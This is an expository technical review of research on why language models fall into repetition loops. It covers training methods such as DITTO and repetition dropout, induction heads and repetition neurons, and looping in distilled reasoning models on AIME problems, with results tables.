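
Xu and colleagues also developed a training method to weaken self-reinforcement, called DITTO (short for pseudo-repetition penalization). They took a sentence from the training data, repeated it until it filled the model's context, and trained the model to lower the probability of each token from one copy to the next. The loss for a token in copy n is

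−log(1 − |pₙ − λpₙ₋₁|)

where pₙ is the token's probability in this copy, pₙ₋₁ is its probability in the previous copy, and λ is a number that sets the rate of decline. The loss is zero when pₙ equals λ times pₙ₋₁. With λ at 0.5, the value used for Wikipedia text, a token with a probability of 0.8 should fall to 0.4 in the next copy, then to 0.2 and 0.1.

They took a model that had already finished likelihood training and trained it for 10,000 more steps on an equal mix of the new loss and ordinary likelihood training. The table compares the resulting model with the original and with one trained by unlikelihood training, an older method that penalises tokens already present in the context. The repetition figures are for greedy decoding of 100 words.

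| Model or text | Perplexity on human text | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 25.68 | 44.20% | 14.50% |
| Unlikelihood training | 25.95 | 7.60% | 0.05% |
| DITTO | 24.33 | 22.00% | 2.85% |
| Human text | – | 1.10% | 0.01% |

DITTO cut repeated sentences by about four-fifths and made the model slightly better at predicting human text. With greedy decoding, human raters chose DITTO's output over the original model's 84% of the time. With nucleus sampling, where the original model looped much less, they still chose DITTO's output 65% of the time.

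Unlikelihood training removed even more repetition, but the model's output was often unrelated to the prompt, and raters preferred DITTO. Unlikelihood training also left self-reinforcement in place. When the researchers gave the model repeated sentences, the probabilities still rose with almost every copy, whereas after DITTO they dropped rapidly. A model can therefore produce few loops and still have this tendency, so counting loops is a poor way to measure it.

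DITTO changes only the weights, and its effect appears in measurements on fixed text with no decoder involved, so the tendency it weakens must be in the weights. The perplexity result also shows that a model doesn't need self-reinforcement of whole sentences to predict ordinary Wikipedia text well.

That need not conflict with the large drop in performance that Vaidya and colleagues found when they weakened GPT-2's recall, because DITTO penalises only sentences repeated back to back. The model can still copy names and set phrases, which the ordinary likelihood training in the mix continues to reward. With a looser version of the loss, which accepted any probability at or below the target, the probability of a repeated sentence fell almost to zero after one copy. Xu and colleagues think this version may also discourage useful repetition, and the text it produced was less like human writing.

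Another variant trained the model on repeated text of at most 150 tokens. The probability of repetition then stayed low over short stretches but gradually rose again in longer texts. This suggests that training on shorter text taught the model to suppress copying within a certain distance but did not remove the tendency to copy. Xu and colleagues leave open whether that tendency comes from the design of the network or some property of the language it learns from.

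## How repeated training text and copying circuits produce loops

Xu and colleagues showed that self-reinforcement is in the weights, but not how it gets there. Other researchers have looked for its origin in training text and in the parts of the network that copy earlier text.

### Repetition in the training text

Ordinary writing repeats itself a little. A Wikipedia article about army uniforms, for example, describes the coat buttons of major generals and then those of brigadier generals in nearly the same words. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models turn this harmless repetition into loops. It measured the share of word pairs in a text that duplicate an earlier pair. "The cat saw the cat" contains four word pairs, one of them a duplicate, so it scores 25%.

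The researchers sorted five collections of text by this score: Wikipedia articles, web pages, court opinions, medical papers and scientific preprints. They split each collection into six parts of equal length, from least to most repetitive, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text also wrote more repetitive text under greedy decoding. The output contained more than ten times as much repetition as the training text. (Repetition within a text is different from training on the same documents several times. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, study the second kind and find that it does the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats.)

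Repetitive texts may differ from others in topic or style, so the correlation doesn't prove that repetition is the cause. Li and colleagues therefore tried an intervention called repetition dropout. During training, they hid the repeated phrases in each passage from attention 60% of the time. Attention is the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is predicting. For a control model, they hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The table gives the results for Wikipedia text, with greedy decoding and nothing hidden during generation.

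| Training method or text | Repeated word pairs | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training only | 47.05% | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33% | 23.50 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.78% | 28.26 |
| Human text | 3.56% | – |

Repetition also fell from 51.74% to 10.15% for court opinions and from 73.96% to 25.24% for web pages.

Repetition dropout leaves repeated words in the training text, and the model still has to predict them, but it often can't look up their earlier appearances. So the experiment mainly shows that loops depend on the model learning to use those appearances. Learning this is useful, since perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 29% without it.

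Seeing a word pair earlier in the text helps a model predict some repeats more than others. Li and colleagues classified 300 repeated word pairs and found that about half served a grammatical function. The rest were split about equally between words tied to the text's theme and set phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier appearance from an ordinary GPT-2, only the theme words became noticeably less probable. A model can predict "of the" from general patterns of English, but it needs the context to predict the name of the crater or general an article is about.

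### Do the other explanations reduce to this one?

Li and colleagues argue that several rival accounts of loops come down to repetition in the training data.

In 2021, Zihao Fu and colleagues attributed repetition loops to high-inflow words. A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities of coming next after each word that could precede it. Many words lead to a high-inflow word, so a text that leaves one soon returns to it. Their remedy merges high-inflow word pairs into single units. In Li and colleagues' replication, this changed 31.1% of the training words and reduced repeated pairs from 47.05% to 41.91%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that recurred within a passage changed 8.1% of the words and did nearly as well, at 43.62%. Merging the same number of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs increased repetition to 52.41%.

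Other researchers blame likelihood training and penalise words already in the context, as unlikelihood training does. Li and colleagues point out that repetition dropout also uses likelihood training, yet produces little repetition. They tested ScaleGrad, a relative of unlikelihood training, which reduced repeated pairs to 12.49%. Penalising only the repeated words gave 17.53%, and penalising an equal number of random earlier words gave 22.97%. Penalising the repeated words worked better, but even the random penalty halved repetition, so the result only partly supports their argument. ScaleGrad raised perplexity to 24.72, a much smaller increase than with repetition dropout.

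Li and colleagues treat self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive text. Their model also usually gave theme words in human writing a higher probability the second time they appeared. In sample outputs, models trained with repetition dropout sometimes repeated a phrase but did not loop endlessly. The by-product explanation is plausible, though Li and colleagues did not repeat Xu and colleagues' measurement of probabilities over many copies.

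Training data may also explain why chat models loop less than base models. Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on three sets of instructions and responses. Before this training, 47.79% of the word pairs in its output were repeats. Training on Alpaca, an instruction set in which 5.54% of pairs are repeats, lowered this to 15.08%. A set built from Wikipedia, with 10.31% repeats, raised it to 54.10%, and a mixture of the two gave 41.63%. The instruction format alone therefore does not prevent loops, but the two sets differ in much besides repetition, so their repetition rates may not explain the different results. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply as models grew to 6.7 billion parameters and then changed little, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself heavily.

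### Models learn to repeat early

Language models also learn to repeat tokens from the context before they learn to predict new ones. Guan and Huang (2023), in *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation*, trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Early in training, at about 90% of positions, the model's top prediction was a token already in the context.

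That figure probably overstates how much the model copies early in training. "The" and the comma appear in almost any passage, so a model that had learned only which tokens are common would also score close to 90%.

Developers usually stop training when performance on unseen text stops improving. Guan and Huang's model reached that point at about step 1,500, when it still predicted far more repeated tokens than human text contains. With further training, repetition fell to roughly the human level, but the model had memorised its small training set and its output no longer fitted the prompts.

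They also found that the model had learned to use distant context more for predicting repeated tokens than new ones. Perplexity on repeated tokens kept improving until the model had about 160 tokens of context, while perplexity on new tokens levelled off at about 50.

Guan and Huang then changed the training text itself, which repetition dropout does not do. They built three training sets of 20,000 examples and counted how often the resulting models fell into loops under greedy decoding:

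- Models trained on ordinary Wikipedia passages looped in 60.42% of texts.
- When each example consisted of 30 unrelated sentences, the rate was 96.04%. Such sentences share common words but have no thread of meaning, so the only long-range pattern to learn is that words recur.
- When the 30 sentences were also chosen so that neighbouring ones shared almost no words, the rate was 1.67%.

The last set is unnatural, since neighbouring English sentences nearly always share words like "the". A model trained on it has almost nothing to copy and learns that nearby words don't recur. Still, the contrast is strong evidence that training text can create or prevent loops. Guan and Huang worked only with GPT-2 and don't explain why models learn repetition first.

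### How an induction head copies

GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers, networks that pass information between tokens through many attention heads. At each position, a head gives the tokens so far weights that add up to 1 and takes information mainly from those with the most weight. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes how two heads in different layers do this together.

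Suppose the context contains "The South Crater is located" and, some sentences later, "The South Crater", with each word a single token.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "is" now also carries the information "preceded by Crater".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Crater" compares the current token with these records and finds a match at "is".
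3. The head gives most of its weight to that position and copies the token there to the output, which makes "is" more probable.

If the decoder picks "is", the same steps then raise the probability of "located", and so on through the sentence. The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it also works on the random strings Xu and colleagues used.

Such a head could produce self-reinforcement because each copy adds more matches, which increases the head's influence. Suppose a matching position gets 100 times the weight of any other, and the context starts with 200 tokens of ordinary text, followed by a 20-token sentence that repeats. Halfway through the second copy, there is one matching position and 229 others, so the match gets 100/(100 + 229), or 30% of the weight. With two earlier copies, the matches together get 45%, with five they get 62%, and with 20 they get 77%. The share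 levels off just below 84%.

Researchers find induction heads by giving a model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row and measuring how much attention weight each head puts on the correct earlier position during the second copy. In *What Survives the Reset*, the sequences are 128 tokens long, so a head that spread its weight evenly over one sequence would score about 0.008. Heads that score above 0.3 count as induction heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores between 0.87 and 0.98 in all eight small open models tested. Switching off the highest-scoring head affected how well a model completed repeated sequences. Switching off the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each position separately, had a similar or larger effect, so copying does not depend on the heads alone.

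According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), induction heads appear suddenly during training, just as models become much better at learning from examples in their context. The two-head circuit is enough to explain copying in a two-layer model, but larger models use more complex mechanisms.

### Neurons and features that promote repetition

Each neuron in a feed-forward block outputs a number called its activation. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons linked to loops in three English models and one Japanese model, with about 2 to 3 billion parameters each. They generated 1,000 looping texts per model and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the loop began and the 30 tokens after. A small number of neurons became much more active, and their activation kept rising as the repetition continued. Most were in the last layer,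 with a second group in the middle layers.

A neuron might become active because of a loop without helping to cause it. To test for this, the researchers took 100 new looping texts per model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the point where each loop began. This removed up to 25% of the loops, or up to 35% with the best settings. In one text, Gemma-2B had generated questions about what readers loved most about their homes and ended by repeating "The driveway?" With 600 neurons off, it produced the driveway question once and continued with a normal sentence.

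Hiraoka and Inui also added 1 to the activation of these neurons in texts that had not looped. This made more of the texts loop than adding 1 to random neurons did, though the random neurons also caused many loops. In a text about stainless steel sink drains, the model finished its sentence and then began copying sentences from before the intervention. They take this as a sign that the neurons promote copying of earlier text, not just tokens that are easy to repeat.

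By their estimate, repetition neurons account for about 30% of the problem, and they leave the other 70% unexplained.

In *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity into a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable topic or pattern. The researchers amplified features one by one and kept those that made the output highly repetitive, with a score of at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives results from amplifying or switching off all of these features in one layer while the models answered requests for lists.

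| Model | Unchanged | Random features amplified | Repetition features amplified | Repetition features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 29 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.18 |

The large increases are partly guaranteed, because Yao and colleagues selected features that increased repetition when amplified. The last column, which shows the effect of switching the features off, is a fairer test because that effect played no part in the selection. The effect was clear for two of the models and small for Gemma. Switching the features off changed little on ordinary factual questions, where the models repeated themselves less to begin with.

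*Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Alibaba's Qwen models. The researchers found features that caused endless loops. Suppressing them reduced loops, and amplifying them in normal text produced repetition. The same features were also active during useful copying, when the model restated a user's question or reproduced the options in a multiple-choice task, although the researchers had expected endless loops and normal repetition to involve different features.

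### How the heads and neurons interact

Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, disabled a model's copying parts to see what else it would lose. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to label another. In one task, the labels separated patterned sequences like "X H X H" from unpatterned ones like "Z E W F". The labels were the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", so the model had to work out the rule from the examples.

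Across five such tasks, switching off 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the network lowered the share of patterned sequences the model labelled correctly by 38 to 68 percentage points. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads lowered it by 53 to 77 points. With both off, the drop exceeded 90% on three of the five tasks, while switching off random heads and neurons made almost no difference. Part of the drop may have come from the model choosing the "no pattern" label more often, because it usually got more of the unpatterned sequences right.

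Doan and colleagues propose a cascade in which induction heads detect a repeated structure and activate the repetition neurons, which then drive the output. Their results fit a looser arrangement at least as well. If the neurons depended entirely on the heads, disabling the neurons would cause no further damage once all the heads were disabled. Disabling both did more damage than disabling the heads alone, which suggests that the neurons also get information from elsewhere, or that the remaining heads still pass some on.

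In text that had started to loop, switching off the late repetition neurons removed up to 40% of the loops. Switching off the top 3% of induction heads also removed many, but switching off more heads brought some loops back. All of these interventions damaged learning from examples. Switching off the repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced loops with less damage. It lowered scores on the labelling tasks by at most 7 points and changed translation scores by less than 1 BLEU point, whereas switching off the late neurons lowered translation scores by up to 12 points. It may therefore be possible to reduce loops while keeping most useful copying.

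### The same loop can have different causes

*Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) tested whether every loop is a copying error, as induction heads and repetition neurons might suggest, by getting a model into the same loop in two ways. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82% led to repetition. For each of these natural loops, they made a second prompt that contained only the repeated words, written out twice. This prompt produced the same loop by giving the model something to copy.

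In natural loops, the model gave the repeated tokens a high probability from the start, whereas in the copied condition the probability began much lower and rose steeply after the second copy. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers selected prompts. They kept natural prompts only if the model generated the repeated words itself, so those words had to be fairly probable. They did not apply this filter to the first copy in the copied condition.

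The researchers estimated how much each attention head favoured the token that would continue the loop over the most probable token that would break it. Two heads favoured continuing in both natural and copied loops, but in natural loops they reached full strength only after two copies, when the context contained an example to copy. Other heads favoured continuing in only one of the two types. Many heads each contributed a little to natural loops and none clearly favoured breaking them, while in copied loops most heads had almost no effect and a few favoured breaking the loop.

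The November 2025 revision also tracks both kinds of loop through training. Copied loops rely on a dedicated network of attention heads that becomes more specialised during training. Natural loops appear early in training and have no clear circuit. The heads attend disproportionately to tokens that carry little information during natural loops. Mahaut and Franzon interpret this as a fallback when the model cannot retrieve relevant context.

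This fits Guan and Huang's finding that models develop a crude tendency to repeat before they learn most other things. That tendency might start a natural loop, and copying might continue it once the context contains two identical phrases. The evidence is limited to small and medium-sized Pythia models. In the smallest, with 70 million parameters, the two conditions looked much more alike. The researchers also measured the heads' contributions without switching any heads off, so they have not shown that each head is necessary.

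### The same training data, different models

If training data alone determined which models loop, models trained on the same text should behave alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models with a simple test. It gives a model two random tokens, takes the most probable next token, and repeats using only the latest two tokens. It then counts how many of 96 random starts end with the model repeating a single token forever. Eight of the 17 models, from seven different families, each had one dominant token that many starts ended on.

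Several of the models had learned from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The table compares some of these.

| Model | Parameters | Starts ending on the most common final token | Starts ending stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 46% | 5% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 47% | 0% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 57% | 0% |
| Pythia | 1 billion | 41% | 37% |
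| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 54% | 0% |

Among the families trained on the Pile, only Pythia often got stuck, and it did so at every size from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. RWKV and Mamba are recurrent, but GPT-Neo is a transformer from the same group as Pythia, so attention doesn't explain the difference. For Pythia and the larger GPT-Neo models, the most common final token was a line break. Those GPT-Neo models reached a line break more often than three of the four Pythia models, but rarely kept producing line breaks.

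Corpus and size alone therefore do not determine which models get stuck in this test. Vera Zúñiga does not identify the cause, because the models also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and data order. Removing near-duplicate documents from the Pile hardly changed the result for Pythia, but training then used part of the remaining text twice. High inflow did not explain the final tokens either. Of the 13 models that could be compared, only one had a final token with higher inflow than most words of similar frequency.

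The comparison can't overturn the experiments of Li and colleagues or of Guan and Huang, who changed the training and measured the result. It also provides little evidence about loops in normal use. With a window of 16 tokens instead of two, the stuck outcomes disappeared in four of six models, and a prompt of nine tokens could change a model's classification. A two-token window is also too short to hold a repeated sentence, so the test barely engages the copying circuits that sustain longer loops. The comparison does raise doubt about how far Mahaut and Franzon's findings extend, because they studied only Pythia models, and other model families trained on the same text behaved differently here.

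### A useful skill that misfires

Much of this evidence suggests that copying is a learned skill that usually helps. Li and colleagues' models predicted human text worse when they couldn't look up repeated phrases, and Doan and colleagues' model largely stopped recognising patterns without its copying parts. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a built-in copying module. They copied better than ordinary models but developed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15. Ordinary models apparently develop these heads because training rewards copying and they have no other way to copy.

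Copying can be selective. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examines sentences in which it makes sense to name the same country twice, and reports that induction heads in Llama-2-7B attended selectively to the repeated name when the context justified it. In a loop, the model's own output supplies that justification. In *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey that includes attacks designed to cause loops, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also attribute loops to copying. They describe an internal bias toward copying that grows into a loop when normal stopping fails. They also describe HAPAX, a training method that gives a model no credit for tokens an induction head could have predicted.

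Copying better explains how a loop continues than how it begins. Most loops persisted when Hiraoka and Inui switched off the repetition neurons, and natural loops seem to start without a clear copying circuit.

None of these studies looked for a representation of how predictable later text will be. Hiraoka and Inui chose neurons that became more active once a loop began, but text in a loop is both more repetitive and more predictable, so some of those neurons might respond to predictability. Mahaut and Franzon measured entropy at each token as the model produced it, but did not test whether any head carried information about the entropy of later tokens. An induction head can work without that information because it uses only the current token and earlier ones, but these experiments would not have detected an additional bias toward predictable text.

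## Why reasoning models get stuck in loops

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. This working, called a chain of thought, is often thousands of tokens long. Developers teach models to produce it in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In distillation, a student model gets ordinary likelihood training on chains of thought written by a stronger teacher model.

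Loops are common enough in reasoning models that DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for its R1 series "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". A long output gives a loop more chances to start. Chains of thought also return often to earlier text, as when the model restates the problem, checks a result again, or writes "Wait" and starts over. *AgentVQA* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports that GLM-4.1V-Thinking, while describing a video of someone arranging shapes, repeatedly wrote that the person "places another triangle next to the circle and the triangle".

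*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loops of statements, like the one above, from loops of digits. Its benchmark, LoopBench, contains 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as calculating square roots to hundreds of digits. Statement loops appeared in less than 3% of answers from each of eight base and instruction-tuned models, but in 4% to 45% of answers from twelve open reasoning models. Digit loops were common in all three types of model. Some of them begin as correct arithmetic, since the decimals of a fraction like 1/7 repeat, and the model's only mistake is failing to stop.

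### How often reasoning models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. Each model could write up to 30,000 tokens per problem. A response counted as looping if the same 30-gram, a run of 30 consecutive words or tokens, appeared in it at least 20 times. The definition is strict because mathematical working often repeats an expression for good reason. A looser definition, 10-grams that appeared 10 times, raised one model's rate from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases the researchers inspected were false alarms.

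The table gives the results for greedy decoding.

| Model | Parameters | Responses with a loop |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 7 billion | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 32 billion | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 | 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ (teacher of OpenThinker3) | 32 billion | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 43% |
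| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 45% |

Higher temperatures reduced looping. Within a family, larger models looped less. The OpenThinker3 students looped more than their teacher, but they are also much smaller, so this comparison mixes the effects of size and distillation. Size can't be the whole explanation, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped nine times as often as QwQ-32B, which is the same size, and more often than even the smallest OpenThinker3 model.

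Pipis and colleagues compared looping on each model's five easiest and five hardest problems, ranked by its accuracy at temperature 0.8. Every family except Phi-4 looped more on the hard ones. The Phi-4 models often found the answer, presented it, and then repeated lines such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens. They got as far as presenting the answer more often on easy problems.

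Duan and colleagues disagree about size, reporting no significant link between looping and either model size or distillation. But their totals combine two kinds of loop that changed in opposite directions. From the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to the 32-billion-parameter version, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3% of answers, while digit loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Statement loops also became rarer with size in the R1-Distill-Qwen models. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) likewise reports fewer loops in larger models, where a loop means a failed AIME attempt in which the model kept returning to a step it had already rejected. The evidence on distillation is less clear, though on LoopBench one distilled model with 8 billion parameters looped about half as often as the standard Qwen3 of the same size.

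### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues blame loops on errors in learning, meaning differences between the probabilities in the training text and those the model learns. Such errors can cause loops, for example, when the model chooses between a step that is hard to learn and an easy step that leads back to earlier text.

Suppose there are n equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. The author of the training text takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and goes back with probability p. A student that can't tell the situations apart sees only the overall frequencies: p for going back and (1 − p)/n for each of the n steps. Likelihood training gives the best score to a model that matches the frequencies, so the student learns exactly those numbers. Pipis and colleagues prove this by finding the probabilities q that minimise the average loss

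−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

where q₀ is the probability of going back. The minimum is at q₀ = p, with every other q equal to (1 − p)/n.

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step has a probability of 0.7 in the training text. The student can't distinguish it from four other steps, so it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five and gives the correct step only 0.14. Going back keeps its probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding picks it. Three indistinguishable steps would be enough to cause this, since 0.7/3 is about 0.23.

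To see whether a real network behaves this way, the researchers trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on a puzzle. A start node leads to a root, five paths branch out from the root, and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists all the connections in random order. The training text then records a walk through the puzzle that, at each node, moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

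Jumping back is easy to learn because the model only has to copy the start node's label from the prompt. Following a path is also easy, since each node along it has one way forward. But at the root, the model has to trace the connections to work out which path leads to the goal. After two million training examples, it still couldn't do this reliably.

Under greedy decoding, the model mostly bounced between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.48% of tests, compared with 20% for choosing a path at random. When the researchers shortened the paths, the model learned to choose correctly at the root and the loops disappeared, even though the training walks still jumped back 30% of the time. On these short paths, a 12-layer network never looped under greedy decoding, but smaller networks did. A 2-layer network went back from the root about 10 times per walk, and a 1-layer network about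 53 times.

These figures come from an October 2026 revision. Pipis and colleagues retrained the puzzle models for it after a reader pointed out a technical error. The error didn't affect the AIME results.

One of the AIME responses shows a similar pattern. The task is to find the probability that, when twelve letters are paired at random to make six two-letter words, the alphabetically last word contains G. The student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, got stuck restating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut the response off where the final loop began and had the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, each continue it five times with greedy decoding. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5 found a useful insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

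The student clearly gave too little probability to steps that would have made progress. It is harder to establish whether the student had spread that probability over many similar-looking steps, as the proposition assumes, because a chain of thought has no fixed list of possible next steps. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

### What "risk aversion" means here

Pipis and colleagues call this mechanism risk aversion, but the proposition doesn't involve a motive of caution. The loss depends only on the probability of the next step, not on anything that happens later, and the student gives the safe step exactly the probability it has in the training text. Sampling at temperature 1 would therefore move forward from the root 70% of the time. Greedy decoding always goes back, because going back has a 30% probability and each individual forward step has less.

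A model with a real bias toward the safe step would give it a probability above 0.3. On the short paths, the 12-layer network gave it 0.29 on average, but the 2-layer network gave it 0.47 and the 1-layer network 0.75. These averages count every visit to the root, so walks with long loops have more weight. Weighting each walk equally lowers the averages for the 2-layer and 1-layer networks to 0.36 and 0.53, still above 0.3. On the longer paths, the 12-layer network also overestimated the safe step early in training, at 0.37, before settling near 0.3. Pipis and colleagues suspect that networks learn common, simple patterns first. If they are right, the excess is a learned bias that larger networks and longer training reduce.

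A preference for predictable later text would favour the opposite choice in this puzzle, which is to leave the root along a path. For a simplified student whose probabilities depend only on the current node, each step after the first on a path has a probability of 0.7, or a surprisal of 0.51 bits. If the student jumps back instead, greedy decoding alternates between a step to the root, also 0.51 bits, and a step back to the start, which has a probability of 0.3 and a surprisal of 1.74 bits. The loop averages 1.13 bits per step, more than twice the surprisal of following a path.

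This argument applies to the letter puzzle but not to every loop. In the puzzle, restating a known fact was probably both the easy step and the one that made later text more predictable.

### Errors that persist

Loops can also form when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, each training walk follows one of the five paths, picked at random, to its end and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. The correct probability for each path at the start is therefore 0.2. The model's predictions were close, with errors of around 0.05 in either direction.

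Those small errors tended to persist, so the model's top choice stayed the same from one visit to the next 80% of the time, compared with about 20% if the errors were independent. Greedy decoding would soon try every path if the errors changed at random between visits, but the model followed its most visited path almost 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 44% of tests. At the positive temperatures tested, accuracy rose to about 99%.

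Self-reinforcement from the latest choice cannot fully explain this persistence. Each time the model takes a path, it adds another example to copy, but the second-ranked path also stayed the same 60% of the time, and greedy decoding never chooses the second-ranked option.

A small change to the training walks removed these loops. The researchers lowered the probability of choosing a path again by 0.1 after the first visit to it. The retrained model, with the same network and loss function, never visited a path twice under greedy decoding and reached the goal every time.

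Pipis and colleagues see a similar pattern in another AIME response, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each digit from 1 to 8 once. The model made an error about the sums of the digits, reached a contradiction, and then derived the same wrong condition and contradiction five more times. When the teacher continued from the first contradiction, it corrected the error in all five attempts.

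The student eventually got past the contradiction but then got stuck repeating a list of digits that add up to 17. This time, the teacher looped too, in every greedy continuation. Its prompt already contained a long, repetitive chain of thought, so a strong model may loop if its starting context is full of a weaker model's repetition.

### Rare looping examples in training

Self-reinforcement occurs in reasoning models too. Pipis and colleagues found that the probability of the top token rose toward 1 in both of these AIME responses. Duan and colleagues saw entropy drop toward zero when loops began. In the original puzzle, though, the probability of jumping back stayed roughly level or drifted down during a loop.

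The researchers then replaced 0.1% of the training walks with walks that only alternated between the start and the root. With this change, the probability of jumping back rose toward 1 in most greedy walks. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34, and accuracy fell from 20% to 10%.

The earlier Bayes calculation also applies here. A looping walk always completes another round trip, while an ordinary walk does so with probability 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so each round trip multiplies the odds of a looping walk by about 4.8. If the probability of a looping walk starts at one in a thousand, it reaches 92% after six round trips.

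Repetitive pages in the training text of real models could have the same effect, though the amount needed depends on the task. For the version with persistent errors, Pipis and colleagues used training data in which 1% of the walks looped. This raised the average probability of the favoured path from 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth.

### Temperature as a partial remedy

In the puzzle with one hard choice, the simplified student moves forward from the root 10% of the time at temperature 0.2, 52% at 0.5 and 70% at 1. But it still cannot distinguish the correct path from the others.

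Errors in learning can also make the output longer. Pipis and colleagues trained one model on walks that sometimes explored wrong paths before finding the right one. At temperature 1, it needed an average of 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it reached the goal within the length limit in about 72% of tests. Temperature almost completely fixed the model with small, persistent errors, whose walks averaged 29.6 steps, compared with 29.9 for the training process. The researchers conclude that temperature works well when learning errors are small but is only a stopgap when they are large. In their AIME tests, smaller models also wrote longer chains of thought than larger ones.

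Some loops persist at temperature 1, as Duan and colleagues found with digits. Higher temperatures can also make the output worse, because they give more probability to the unreliable tail of unlikely tokens. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model solve programming problems with long chains of thought. At temperatures up to 1, it solved between 61% and 64% of them, whichever sampling rule they used. At 1.3, it solved 51% with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, but 63% with rules that cut off the tail more strictly.

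Another option is a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the raw score of every token that has already appeared in the output. For its 2026 model Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for general reasoning, but a temperature of 0.6 and no penalty for precise coding, where the same names have to recur. A penalty of 1.5 divides a repeated token's odds against new tokens by about 4.5. That can prevent a loop from starting but does little once one is established. If the looping token has a probability of 0.99 and all its competitors are new, the penalty lowers it only to 0.96. Wang and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.2 stopped one of three kinds of loop in a commercial code-analysis tool, but not the other two.

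### Errors in learning or a preference?

Learning errors explain the main patterns in the AIME results. A student with less capacity than its teacher fails to learn some of the teacher's steps but can still easily imitate "Wait" and restatements of the problem. Hard problems contain more of the steps the student failed to learn. Instruction-tuned models often loop less, plausibly because their training text rarely goes back over earlier steps.

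A preference for predictable text could produce the same patterns. Looping could help a model avoid more surprisal when the next step is harder to predict, which would apply most to small models and difficult problems. The AIME results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The text before a loop also doesn't show whether a model repeats itself because it hasn't learned how to continue or because repetition is a way out of text that is hard to predict. Duan and colleagues found that statement loops usually follow a stretch in which the model makes the same attempts in different words, often using "But" and "Wait". Such words tend to occur where the next token is uncertain. A monitor that tracked the models' internal states caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens before the wording began to repeat, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal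 outputs.

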